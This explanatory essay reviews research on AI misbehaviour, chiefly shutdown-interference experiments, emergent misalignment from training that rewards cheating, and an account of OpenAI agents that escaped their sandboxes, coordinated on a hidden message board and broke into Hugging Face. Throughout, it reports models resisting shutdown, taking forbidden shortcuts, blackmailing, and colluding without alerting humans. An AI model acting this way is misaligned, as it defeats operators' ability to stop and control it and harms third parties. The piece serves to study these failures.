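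OpenAI researchers found a weaker effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the model gave no misaligned answers on their main measure. However, a part of the network that they associate with a "toxic persona" became more active, which they took as a possible early warning of misalignment.

The insecure-code result has also replicated inconsistently. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 openly available models showed it in both training runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight openly available models and finds that they range from hardly susceptible to very susceptible. It also warns that a model can score badly because it has become less capable, even if its disposition hasn't changed.

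Other results cast doubt on the explanation. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes fine-tuning a model on odd but harmless preferences. Between 4.5% and 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned, similar to the 4.0% another team obtained with malicious code. If any unusual data can produce rates this low, they are weak evidence that a model has taken on a villain's character. These results don't explain why the teaching version of the insecure code had so little effect on GPT-4o, or why permission mattered so much at Anthropic.

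The word "disposition" may also make the result sound more settled than it is. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions repeatedly and found that narrowly fine-tuned models often contradicted themselves, while the leading commercial models rarely did. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that when a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, the effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Some of these models do have lasting tendencies, as the tests after safety training show, but these may be closer to a collection of habits than to one consistent character.

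All of these experiments are somewhat artificial. Anthropic used real training tasks, but it selected exploitable ones and told the model how to exploit them, and the tests of misconduct were staged. The experiments show what can happen when training rewards cheating, but they can't show how often it happens in commercial training or whether reward hacking in training contributed to a real incident such as the attack on Hugging Face.

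### Whether better practice would prevent it

Schreiber and Goldstein call emergent misalignment an "avoidable training artifact", the conclusion that best fits the design-error view. They saved copies of their models during training and found that most had learned to write insecure code before they became generally misaligned. In five of the seven runs where the problem appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. This wasn't possible with GPT-4o, but training it in much smaller steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill.

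In the same study, however, all 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and no stopping point avoided this while preserving 90% of the skill. The test included questions about safety and harm, so part of the change was what the training had taught. Larger models tended to be more affected by both the medical advice and the insecure code. If that trend held, the problem would worsen as models grew, but it may not hold. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the two newest models were the least susceptible, although the other models didn't follow a consistent pattern.

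Early stopping also depends on the developer suspecting a problem. To find the safe point, Schreiber and Goldstein compared each model with a matching model trained on secure code. A developer that hadn't noticed the flaws in its data would have no reason to train the matching model, though it could still test the saved copies for general misconduct. When training rewards cheating, there may be no convenient place to stop. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, misalignment rose along with the cheating, so a developer would have had to halt training before the model learned to cheat at all.

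## Refusing to be shut down, or following unclear instructions

Emergent misalignment starts with faulty training, but a trained model may also misbehave because of the instructions someone gave it for a task. Instructions are much easier to change than training, so researchers can reword them and see whether the behaviour stops. The best-known test of this kind involved models that interfered with their own shutdown, as Omohundro had predicted his chess robot would.

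### Palisade's first tests

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, each model received a message that the computer would shut down. Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) reports that o3, then OpenAI's most capable model, interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

Nobody had told o3 to permit the shutdown, so those runs are weak evidence of disobedience. Palisade therefore repeated the test with the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given this instruction. Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and xAI's Grok 3 never interfered, with or without the instruction.

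Critics objected that the instructions still conflicted, because a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish the problems. Palisade then tried four clearer versions, ranging from an instruction to allow the shutdown even if the task was incomplete to one that gave this priority over any other instruction. Interference became less common, but Codex-mini, an OpenAI programming model, still interfered in 47% of runs even though its instructions covered incomplete tasks.

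### The re-test at Google DeepMind

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) describes a re-test in which a Google DeepMind team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each set of instructions. When the model requested its third problem, it learned that its next request would trigger the shutdown, so it had to make that request to comply.

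| What the instructions said | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions, and the model should keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown under either of the last two wordings, in 500 runs each.

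The 7% is less alarming than it looks because the team counted anything except an immediate request as non-compliance, including handing in answers early. Palisade counted only successful interference. The new wording both ranked the instructions and explained how to comply, so the rise from 84% to 100% has two possible causes. The team had noticed that Gemini sometimes issued no command, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown.

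Gemini's written reasoning supports the idea that it was confused. Whenever it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote about finishing its main task or saving its work. In 89% of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. A reader of the post objected that the original instructions weren't very ambiguous. The reader argued that someone taking a maths quiz wouldn't hide their pen if they had been told to give it up when anybody tried to take it. One of the researchers thought a better comparison was an escape room, where a player who hears that taking the key will end the game may assume that the real puzzle is how to take it without ending the game.

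Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the results point more to accidents caused by ambiguous instructions than to misalignment, by which they mean a model pursuing its own agenda. If misalignment also includes pursuing a goal by unintended means, the behaviour is both an accident and misalignment. An operator in a real emergency would also have trouble stopping a model that mistook the shutdown order for part of a puzzle.

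The re-test also helps explain why Palisade's clearer wording had not worked as well. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's versions in its own environment, they were less effective than the team's wording. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, which reports a participant's one-week research project, found the same difference using Palisade's code. With Palisade's wording, o4-mini interfered in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. With wording modelled on DeepMind's, it never interfered in 100 runs, though a true rate of up to about 3% could still produce no cases in a sample that small.

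### Grok 4 and the position of the instruction

Palisade later extended its tests to 13 models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, interfered with shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when they had no instruction to comply. Adding that instruction to the user's message reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was told that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

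Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that most of the results for the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. He adds that this was one study of one task, in which continuing to work did no significant harm. His point about Grok 4 is less convincing because it depends on where the instruction appears. The 23.4% for o4-mini came from runs with the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user's message.

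OpenAI trains its models to prioritize developers' instructions over users', so putting the shutdown instruction in the developer's instructions should have made it more effective. Instead, Palisade found that the models it tested interfered with shutdown more often. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* reports that Grok 4's interference rate rose from 72% to 97%, slightly above its 92.6% rate without any instruction. The outlet is a weak source for exact figures, but the increase matches Palisade's earlier finding.

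Unclear wording doesn't easily explain this, since only the instruction's position changed. Perhaps the models gave more weight to the nearer request, because the user's message then asked for the maths without mentioning any exception. Palisade said it did not know the reason. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on the legal governance of AI agents, concludes that even a firmly worded instruction is only one more consideration for the model to weigh, and points out that a model's output has no effect until the program running the model acts on it. So even if the cause is in the model, the program may be the better place to prevent harm.

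### What a change of wording can show

These experiments suggest testing the design-error view against the system-property view by fixing the instructions. If the behaviour stops, the wording explains it, and if it persists, the explanation must be something the model learned in training. By this test, the design-error view fits Gemini, o3 and GPT-5 well. It fits Grok 4 less well, because that model usually interfered until its instructions put shutdown above everything else.

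The test is too simple, however, because the models also differed when the wording was the same. Without any instruction about shutdown, o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs and Claude 4 Opus in none. Training can explain that difference, whereas wording can only explain why the same model behaves differently under different instructions.

A clear instruction may also override a tendency without removing it. Thorstad gives the example of his dog obeying an order to drop something it wanted to eat. In a comment on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one reader argued that the models had probably worked out that avoiding shutdown would help with their task, but gave more weight to an explicit order. The reader expected such orders to prevent only the behaviour they named, so a model might still do something else that nobody had thought to forbid.

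One of the researchers replied that if developers can state limits in ordinary language, and models put those limits above their tasks, the worst dangers become much more manageable. Another reader asked whether a general statement, such as "your real goal is to obey the intent of the user", would stop the interference. The reader doubted it, and so did the researcher, who said that a model in such a strange situation wouldn't know what the user intended.

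That answer is a problem for the design-error view. Adding a specific instruction is an easy fix, but someone has to know it is needed. Most developers can foresee wanting to switch a model off, but they are less likely to foresee that an agent writing a sales report will find a colleague's password.

### Finishing the task or staying alive

Besides ambiguous instructions, two other things could explain why the models resisted shutdown. Training may have given them a strong tendency to finish tasks, or they may have some preference for survival. The most useful evidence on survival comes from a control experiment at DeepMind, in which the order to shut down arrived only after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini in all 500 of theirs, even with the original instructions. A model that valued survival for its own sake would have had as much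 reason to resist after the last problem as before it. But the experiment can't separate ambiguity from a tendency to finish tasks, because under either explanation the model would comply once the task was done.

Palisade found some evidence of a survival drive. When it told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again", all the models it tested interfered with shutdown substantially more often. But Palisade thought they had probably recognised the situation as fictional. At DeepMind, telling Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced made no difference once the instructions clearly put shutdown first. If these models prefer to survive, a clear instruction can apparently override that preference. Palisade's researchers said in the comments that a survival drive was mostly not a good explanation.

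Another commenter on Palisade's post suggested that training might produce the behaviour without any wish to survive. Developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and the models may act as if a hidden grader were still marking them. To test this, the commenter rewrote the instructions so that a model earned points for the task until a shutdown notice arrived, and after that only for shutting down. Adding the "never run again" warning to this version did not noticeably increase interference. The test was informal, and the commenter had refined the wording on two of the models, but the explanation predicts this result.

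If the explanation is right, it doesn't refute the system-property view, because Russell's coffee robot also has no wish to survive. Developers reward models for finishing tasks because customers want that, so they could produce this tendency without making an obvious mistake. But several capable models never interfered in Palisade's first tests, so the tendency isn't inevitable at current levels of capability.

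### Tests of newer models

Later experiments test more directly whether models disobey because their instructions are unclear or because they are trying to complete a task. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven computing tasks, each with an approved method and a shortcut that most versions of the task prohibited. In some tasks, the shortcut meant interfering with shutdown controls. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one.

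Making the rule vague raised the rate by 4.8 percentage points. Blocking the approved method, so that only the shortcut could finish the task, raised it by 15.7 points, from 4 to 37 of 210 runs. Describing the task as critical had no effect, and adding what the researchers call existential framing lowered the rate by 0.5 points. Needing the shortcut seems to have mattered more than being unsure of the rule, though these figures cover all seven tasks, not just those involving shutdown.

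Ignorance of the rules was rarely the whole explanation. In 69 of the 83 cases that the researchers confirmed, the model had opened the relevant policy or another document stating the limits before it acted. Better instructions still helped. In a small follow-up where the approved method was blocked, reminding the Gemini models of the policy reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18. Giving the models an approved way to report the obstacle worked just as well.

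Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven models by inserting stop requests into recordings of programming work. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator. In 63,000 tests across three sets of recordings, the average rate of non-compliance ranged from 0.8% to 3.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% in any set. These rates aren't comparable with Palisade's, because *ShutdownMod* measured whether a model stopped, not whether it would interfere with a shutdown mechanism.

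The researchers also ran the test without the signature check and planted false stop requests in files that the models read while working. The results below are for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not stop, with check | Did not stop, without check | Obeyed a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
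| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A request to stop can be clear and still leave doubt about who sent it. Fable 5 often continued when it couldn't check the sender, but it was also hard to fool, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped for anyone. An agent that anybody can halt by planting a sentence in a file isn't safe either. The signature check may not explain all of the improvement, because the version without it also didn't tell the models which operator to trust.

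Some models carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine. In recordings of real developers at work, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses followed a successful check, although these were under 1% of all responses. Confusion accounts for some non-compliance there too. In 18.5% of the classified non-compliant responses, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. In others, the model's stated reason was that the task came first or was nearly finished. Non-compliance was lowest in all three sets of recordings when the message described the task as cancelled, which fits the task-completion explanation because a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish.

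Task completion doesn't explain everything, however. Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper from two University of California campuses in which completing a task would shut down another AI model. All seven models tested defied their instructions to protect the other model. A reader of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which most models blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace them, even when they had no assigned goal. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

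Palisade had also suggested that models might imitate characters in their training data who try to avoid death or escape limits. Models would still have learned to resist shutdown in training, but more from these stories than from pursuing goals. Behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right. *Model Incrimination* (2026) points out that a worrying action can result from simple confusion. In October 2025, Palisade said it still had no robust explanation for why models resist shutdown, according to TRT World (2025).

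## Attempts to measure where failures come from

The shutdown experiments often don't show whether the model was pursuing something its developers didn't want or was confused. Other researchers have looked for quantitative evidence on such questions by repeating tasks many times, sorting past incidents by cause, or surveying experts.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

A model that pursues a wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time it gets the same task, while a model that is only confused should fail in varying ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) based a measurement on this idea in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They did the research in the summer of 2025 through an Anthropic fellowship programme.

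They gave a model the same task many times and compared the outcomes with the right one. The average squared error then has two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average outcome and the right one. Variance is how widely individual outcomes scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures follow no pattern.

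In a programming task, the outcome is 1 if the agent's code passes a test and 0 if it fails, and the right outcome is always 1. An agent that fails every time has an average of 0, so its error is 1, all of it bias. An agent that passes half the time at random has an average of 0.5. Its squared bias is 0.5², or 0.25, and its variance is also 0.25, because every outcome is 0.5 away from the average.

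| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Passes nine times in ten | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

For a single test, the share of error due to variance always equals the pass rate. If the pass rate is p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the variance divided by the error is p. The measure is more informative over several tests, because Hägele and colleagues total the variance and the error separately across tests before dividing. Suppose two agents each fail a tenth of the time on a set of ten tests. If one always fails the same test and passes the rest, its share is 0. If the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing each test, its share is 0.9.

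### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues mainly tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They gave the models multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming tasks, and questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task. For the multiple-choice questions they mainly used a logarithmic version of the formula, but squared errors gave similar results.

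For every task and each of these models, variance made up a larger share of the error when the model reasoned longer or took more actions. A commenter on RobertM's critical post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, called the result trivial, arguing that harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes count as variance. The table suggests otherwise. On a single test, an agent's errors become more consistent as its pass rate falls, and an agent facing a task far beyond its ability will fail every time.

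Difficulty could still explain the pattern in some other way, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at the median reasoning length and found that the two halves were about equally accurate, but errors were much less consistent in the longer half. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument might plausibly support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could support more. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. This is a reasonable doubt about the multiple-choice results, but it is less convincing for the programming tasks, which had no list of answers to choose from and showed the same pattern.

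The effect of model size was less clear. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. The paper states in its summary that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", which RobertM called selective emphasis. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, errors became more consistent with size in four of five groups of questions.

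One of the researchers replied in the comments that two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison showed a robust link between intelligence and inconsistent errors. Neither is strong evidence about large language models. One is a survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how coherently they behaved. The other used very small networks, which the researchers trained to imitate a procedure for moving step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right destination before they learned to reach it reliably. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues themselves say that the relationship between intelligence and how incoherent errors are is inconsistent.

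They take their results as some evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal it was not trained to pursue. In their example, a model intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

If they are right, the system-property view is wrong about part of the mechanism. An agent that breaks a rule to serve its goal should do so fairly reliably whenever the same situation arises. But the result also gives little support to the design-error view, because random failures would still occur even if developers made no mistakes.

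The standard engineering remedy for random failures is to repeat the work and combine the results. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, so averaging ten left about a tenth of it, but the bias stayed the same. They point out that an agent acting in the world often can't use this remedy, because it can't undo an action and try again.

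### What the measure can't distinguish

RobertM objects that a model's bias, meaning its consistent failures, may come from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably doesn't know the chemistry. The method also assumes that the marking is correct, so if a faulty test rejected good code, the method would count this as bias in the agent.

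Unclear instructions can also produce bias. In Palisade's tests, Grok 4 interfered with shutdown 72% of the time under one wording and 2% of the time under the clearest. By the squared-error formula, bias makes up 72% of the error in the first case. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with systematic misalignment, yet most of this bias disappeared when the wording changed. In the second case, variance makes up 98% of the remaining error, although there is no reason to think that clearer instructions made Grok 4 more erratic.

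The results also depend on the test. When Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers on almost every attempt. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the data. Palisade's first tests recorded what models did rather than what they said, and in those tests Sonnet 4 never interfered with shutdown.

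An agent can also vary its behaviour while pursuing a single aim. The agent with the sales report might get the missing figures with a colleague's password in one run and from someone's private backup in the next. A researcher would find variance if they recorded its methods, but bias if they recorded whether it kept to its permissions. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to act unpredictably, as poker players do when they decide whether to bluff.

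In another reply, one of the researchers agreed that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. The researcher preferred "cross-sample error-consistency" and said the team hadn't studied whether errors within a single run are related.

That is a serious gap for agents. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 worked together in a sustained effort. Their attack was organised even if most repetitions of the same test would have gone differently.

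RobertM also asks why anyone should be reassured by a model with a tiny bias and a much larger variance. The researcher answers that if such a model did pursue a goal it wasn't trained for, the goal would vary between copies of the model and over time. This would make it harder for many copies to work towards the same bad end, but it is less reassuring if one run can do serious damage.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, and this distinction matters most for the dispute over design errors. The first part is the difference between what developers wanted and what they rewarded, as with the boat that circled the lagoon. The second is the difference between what they rewarded and what the model does, as with the agent that ignored the coin. The experiments can't show how large each part is in practice, because the researchers chose tasks with known right answers and believed that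 misspecified rewards played no meaningful role in them.

They worry that greater capability would shrink both the second part and the variance, so the first part would come to dominate wherever rewards are poorly specified. Badly chosen rewards would then be the main problem, which fits the design-error view wherever someone could have written a better reward.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests classifying failures by what would fix them. An agent might lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needed, or have all the information and do the wrong thing anyway. Repeating the relevant facts just before the decision should fix the first kind of failure, and giving the agent an easy way to ask for more information should fix the second. The post predicts that these two remedies would fix a large majority of cases, but doesn't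 test this.

The earlier experiments with forbidden shortcuts slightly support the prediction. Reminding the Gemini models of the policy made them much less likely to take a shortcut. The models may have forgotten the policy, or the reminder may have made it seem more important.

Hägele and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and each programming attempt had to end within an hour or 250 messages. The results may not hold for newer agents that work for much longer.

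### Assigning workplace incidents to developers

In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) tried to count human mistakes directly. They started with 1,256 cases from the AI Incident Database and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to pick out the incidents that happened at work and match them to job tasks, such as legal research.

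They also surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about the traits an AI system should have for each task. The survey used twelve pairs of opposites, such as imaginative or practical, and fast or explainable. GPT-5 then read news reports of each incident and judged whether the AI had shown a trait the workers didn't want. If it had, GPT-5 also judged whether the incident would still have happened with the opposite trait. This produced 378 cases in 179 incidents, where a case is one task in one incident.

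The researchers counted a case against developers if the surveyed developers preferred the trait that the workers didn't want. If both groups wanted the same thing, they put the case under other causes. They attributed 293 cases to developers and 85 to other causes. The paper gives the developers' share as 73.6%, although 293 out of 378 is 77.5%.

Much of this result follows from the rule for assigning blame. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues write as if developers had deliberately designed the unwanted traits, but their evidence is a survey of developers who aren't shown to have built any of the systems involved. In the legal sector, for instance, the most common complaint was that the AI had been imaginative when lawyers needed it to be practical. A South African legal team used a tool called Legal Genius AI, and case law it had invented ended up in an urgent court filing. If the surveyed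 developers had said they liked imagination in legal research, the invented cases would have been counted as the developers' fault, though hardly any developer could have wanted false citations.

The rule also has no category for the system itself. If an AI behaved in a way that neither its developers nor its users wanted, as the system-property view would predict, the case would go under other causes, along with users' mistakes and anything else that went wrong. The 85 cases therefore can't be treated as a count of failures that arose from the systems, or the 293 as a count of design errors.

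A single difference between developers and workers was enough to count a case against developers, and one case could involve several unwanted traits. If a case involved three, and the two groups had an independent one-in-three chance of disagreeing about each, the chance of at least one disagreement would be 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. This invented example shows how modest disagreement about each trait can cause most cases to be counted against developers.

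Some of the traits also come close to describing failure itself. In the most common mismatch, present in 58.8% of cases, the AI was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". Almost any system that gets something wrong could be called imprecise. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't definitively establish causes.

Their close reading of individual incidents is better evidence, because it concerns the people who ran the systems. Amazon used an automated system to manage its Flex delivery drivers and fired some of them based mainly on punctuality, with little human review. Drivers lost work because of traffic or bad weather. An engineer said that people inside Amazon considered the programme a great success whose benefits "far outweigh the collateral damage".

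This was a human choice, so the design-error view fits it better than the system-property view does, although the choice was deliberate. As with Uber's disabled brake, the company's priorities explain more than any one engineer's carelessness. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also say that such pressures shape developers' decisions.

### Asking the experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to compare AI risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. It had three rounds, in late 2025.

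Its 24 categories of risk came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which draws on 74 earlier frameworks and 1,725 documented risks. Two of the categories come close to separating human causes from AI ones. *Weapons and cyberattacks* covers harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon. *Dangerous capabilities* covers harm that could come from misuse, misalignment or an accident.

The experts gave dangerous capabilities the same severity rating as weapons and cyberattacks, 3.49 out of 5. Assuming no additional safeguards, they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. A catastrophe was an event on the scale of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They put the chance at about 17% for misalignment, which is a separate category, and 16.6% for competition between developers or states, the clearest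 structural risk on the list.

These figures give no reason to think that the experts saw AI mainly as a weapon for people to use or mainly as a hazard in itself. But they can't settle the question, because the categories overlap. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could plausibly belong to both of the first two categories, but the repository's coders put each risk only in the one that seemed most relevant. The percentages are also averages of personal judgements about events that have never happened.

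The experts expected pragmatic, cost-effective precautions to roughly halve the chance of catastrophe from misalignment, to 9%. Saeri and colleagues did not define these precautions, so each expert may have imagined something different. The estimate could be used to support the design-error view, because ordinary care removes half of the risk, or to oppose it, because half remains.

In their written reasons, one expert described dangerous capabilities as emerging when developers scale up AI systems, which makes these capabilities difficult to predict and control. Another held developers primarily responsible because they decide a model's design and critical settings. The two opinions are compatible, though they seem to come from opposite sides of the dispute, because the first is about what can be predicted and the second is about who should act.

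The experts largely agreed on who is responsible. For nearly all of the risks, they rated the developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. They gave much lower ratings to members of the public affected by AI.

This agreement supports the design-error view less than it seems to. The seven kinds of actor on the list were all people or institutions, so nobody could assign responsibility to the AI itself. Saeri and colleagues also defined responsibility as a combination of who ought to lead efforts to address a risk, who has the skills and resources to do so, and who contributes to the harm. A developer could deserve a high rating on the first two even if no amount of care would have prevented the behaviour.

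## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

Two detailed accounts of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 show how human mistakes and an agent's behaviour combined in a single event, which surveys and incident counts can't show. OpenAI published a technical report in August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning from outside the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

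The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. It had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag to prove that it had broken into its target. Under the instructions, it had to use one specified weakness, and any other route would count as a failure.

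About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without some of its usual safeguards.

### Warnings from May to early July

The first signs came during ordinary training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had set an impossible task by mistake. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried but failed to get online through Artifactory, a program that supplied OpenAI's agents with software packages.

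Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. The next day, more agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they could use it without breaking in.

By 26 May, agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. The agents continued, and on 26 June, during an ExploitGym run, they gained administrator control of Artifactory.

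A security alarm went off on 27 June. Staff traced it to the ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. It continued, and on 4 July the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory.

While investigating the crash, OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken administrator control. It took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new research work and blocked the flaws it knew the agents had used. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response were not aware at that time of the message board or the importance of the agents' messages. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were online again just after midnight on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt Artifactory came into service.

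### How the attack spread

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents from 7 July, some with enough computing budget to run for days. On the evening of 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible. It found that it could leave notes in the rebuilt Artifactory and asked other agents for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

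On 10 July, an agent found publicly exposed Hugging Face logins that worked and shared them on the board. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one machine to having administrator access in several parts of the company's network, and they later downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July, while following up another alarm.

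Most agents never found the message board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of them used it. But Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it. Both the example of other agents and direct requests seem to have mattered a great deal. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it.

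Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, according to automated checks that the investigators ran on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. The investigators saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

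A few agents held back. One judged the attack malicious and so stayed out of it, and another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, a second agent vetoed the idea as manipulative, even though they would have sent the email from a computer that agents had hacked. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

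Unclear instructions are a weaker explanation here than in the shutdown experiments, because the agents had a clear rule about how to solve the task, discussed it at length and worked hard to get around it.

### The conditions that people had set

OpenAI's figures show that the agents' conduct was closely linked to tasks they could not do. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one (0.93/198 compared with 0.07/700). Part of the gap may be because an agent that solves its task can stop, which leaves it less time to find the board. But the agents' written reasoning also shows that many turned to cheating after deciding their task was impossible.

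ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks can't be solved using the specified weakness, yet the share that no model has solved is smaller. This may be because models earned credit for some of these tasks by other routes, since OpenAI's version of the test checked the flag but not how the agent had obtained it.

To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The longer an agent could reason, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and use the message board.

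OpenAI had also removed safeguards. It switched off its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous cybersecurity work, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It gave the agents short, general instructions instead of the fuller ones in its products, which tell a model to stay within bounds. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, it found that its production set-up can reduce this tendency more than 100-fold, though the report attributes the reduction to ChatGPT's set-up in one place and to Codex's in another.

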